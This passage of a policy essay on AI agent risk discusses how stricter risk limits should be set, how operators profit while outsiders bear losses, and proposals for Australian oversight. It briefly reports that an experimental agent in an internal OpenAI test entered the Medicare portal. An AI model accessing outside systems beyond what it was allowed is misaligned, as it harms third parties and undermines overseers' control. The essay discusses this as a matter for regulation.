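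Expert estimates for agents are also far weaker than those for road deaths. Developers hold much of the evidence, and most Americans don't trust the people who run those companies. An expert body that relied on this evidence might be right and still fail to persuade the public. Public opinion can't replace the evidence, because the participants who wanted skiing to be 12 times safer weren't providing data about skiing accidents. It makes sense for experts to estimate how often agents cause harm and how bad it is, and for elected governments to decide how much stricter the limit should be when people haven't agreed to the risk. Britain's factor of ten is one such decision, and it is public, so people can argue for a different one.

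Without such a decision, operators will take risks that are worthwhile only for themselves. Suppose an agent saves its operator $100 on each task, with an expected loss of $10 to the operator and $150 to outsiders. The operator gains $90 and will continue, although the operator and outsiders together lose $60. A survey of the operator's customers would miss this, because the outsiders aren't customers. Making the operator pay for the outsiders' losses would remove the incentive, if the outsiders can find out whose agent caused them.

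Medicare covers Australians whether or not they use AI agents, so they could not have avoided the risk by choosing a different product. According to The Straits Times, the University of Sydney researcher Rebecca Johnson proposes requiring AI companies that operate in Australia to follow its rules and report regularly on how they evaluate their agents. She wants those evaluations to examine how an agent pursues its goal as well as whether it succeeds. But the agent that entered the Medicare portal was an experimental model in an internal OpenAI run, not a product on sale to Australians. Rules that apply only to products sold in a country would not protect its residents from tests that companies run elsewhere.
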